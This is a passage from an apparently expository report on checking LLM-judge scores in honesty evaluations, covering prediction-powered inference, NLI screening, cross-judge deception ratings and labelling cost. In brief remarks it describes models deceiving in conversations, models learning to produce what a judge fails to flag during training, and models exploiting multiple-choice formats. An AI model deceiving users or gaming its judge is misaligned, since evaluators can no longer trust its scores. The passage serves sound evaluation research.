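In the example, the best weight is about 0.15, and the estimate is 2.5% + 0.15 × (11.6% − 12%), or 2.4%. Even with unlimited automatic scores, using the judge would reduce the number of human labels needed by only about 12%. If half of the pairs were contradictions, the same judge would reduce it by about 64%. Prediction-powered inference is therefore most useful when the behaviour is common or the judge is very accurate. An evaluator can estimate the reduction from a small pilot.

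The method also needs labelled pairs that represent the whole set. If the evaluator deliberately makes half of the labelled pairs contradictions, people and a 90% accurate judge will both report a rate of 50% on them. The basic correction is then zero, and the estimate stays at 11.6%. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen because it tolerates a different mix of labels as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler prefers prediction-powered inference for comparing models because those error rates often change. An evaluator can address both concerns by drawing a random labelled sample from each model under the same conditions as the main test.

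Even this doesn't fully correct for a poor judge. In Fiedler's biology test, prediction-powered inference correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8, and most of the intervals excluded the true difference. Evaluators who choose which pairs to label as they go also need a method designed for that. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most applications to AI evaluation assume a fixed sampling scheme, though some newer methods allow choices that depend on earlier results.

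### How strict the checks need to be

The evaluator doesn't need every check for every use of a score. The scheme below is a recommendation inferred from the evidence. Each row requires a written definition and a cut-off fixed in advance.

| Use of the score | What the evaluator needs |
|---|---|
| Choosing pairs for people to read | An estimate of how many contradictions the judge misses |
| Ranking models | Error rates for each model, and a ranking that survives a change of judge and prompt |
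| Reporting a rate | A random labelled sample from each model, and an interval that includes uncertainty about the judge |
| Training a model on the score | New human labels for the trained model's answers, and a final test with a different judge |

Metric errors matter least in screening because people read every flagged pair before anyone draws a conclusion. In the example with 1,000 pairs, reviewers read 116 flagged pairs and find 18 of the 20 contradictions. The 98 false alarms take time to read but do no other harm. A missed contradiction is more serious because nobody will read that pair.

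Brackin's audit used an NLI judge to screen pairs before three LLM judges checked them. The LLM judges unanimously rejected 562 pairs that the NLI judge had scored above 0.95 for probability of contradiction. These false alarms added little expense, since the whole run on 123 companies cost about 8 dollars. The missed contradictions were more worrying. In an earlier pilot, the LLM judges also checked pairs that the NLI judge had not flagged, and 112 of the 126 contradictions they confirmed had scored below its cut-off.

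The pilot compared longer passages, so the NLI judge may miss fewer contradictions between the short statements in the final version. Nobody has established that the LLM judges were right. One reviewer considered 45 of 71 NLI-flagged pairs from the pilot genuine contradictions, but the LLM judges dismissed 57 of the 71, including at least 31 that the reviewer accepted. Still, an evaluator who uses an NLI judge for screening should also read a sample of the pairs it discards.

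A bias that varies between models affects their ranking, though a constant bias may not. Fogliato and colleagues had three models judge the same conversations for deception. The table shows the percentage of conversations in which each judge found no deception.

| Judge | GPT-5.5's conversations | Opus 4.7's conversations | Grok 4.3's conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82 | 64 | 50 |
| Opus 4.7 | 80 | 97 | 67 |
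| Grok 4.3 | 95 | 99 | 97 |

GPT-5.5 ranked first with itself as the judge, second with Opus 4.7 and last with Grok 4.3. Judges can also give similar totals while disagreeing about individual conversations. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 gave almost the same overall figure for GPT-5.5's 120 conversations, but they disagreed on 26 of them, and both flagged only 10 of the 36 that at least one flagged. Fogliato and colleagues advise against treating a gap between models as decisive if it is smaller than the change caused by a reasonable alternative, such as using another judge.

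A published rate needs stronger support because readers will take the number literally. Its interval should account for errors in judging as well as the limited number of conversations. Fogliato and colleagues acknowledge that their intervals account only for the limited number of conversations. If there are too few labels or the judge is too poor, the evaluator can still describe the flagged examples that people have confirmed, without claiming to know how common they are.

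Training is the most demanding use of a score because the model learns to produce whatever the judge fails to flag. Error rates measured before training no longer apply, as DECODE's re-ranking experiment showed on a small scale, so people have to label new answers from the trained model.

### Is it worth the cost?

Automatic scores are popular largely because human labels are expensive, but checking those scores also requires some human labels. Measuring error rates separately for two models doubles the number of labels, and a new model version may need another set. Estimating a 2% error rate to within one percentage point takes about 750 labelled pairs per model. If two people each spend a minute on every pair, the labelling takes 25 hours of work per model.

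This objection is serious for a small team that wants to monitor many models, but much less so for a developer deciding whether to release one. An evaluator who claims less can also use cheaper methods. Checking the definition, testing scrambled pairs and changing the prompt need very little labelling, and any of these checks can reveal that a score is unusable before anyone pays for more. Screening with a judge and publishing only confirmed examples is also honest and fairly cheap. But a judge's errors still affect the score when an evaluator can't afford to measure them and leaves them out of the report.

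Fixed-choice questions, like those Moore and colleagues used to study values, can be scored without the judge. Bean and colleagues warn that models can exploit multiple-choice formats, while free text is more realistic but takes more resources to evaluate.

For many honesty evaluations, a sensible compromise is to use fixed choices for the main measurement and have people read a smaller sample of free answers on the same topics. The fixed choices should include a way to express uncertainty. If the only possible answers to "Do you have preferences?" are "yes" and "no", a model that cannot tell has to guess, and its guesses will contradict each other. Adding "I cannot tell" lets it give the same honest answer every time.
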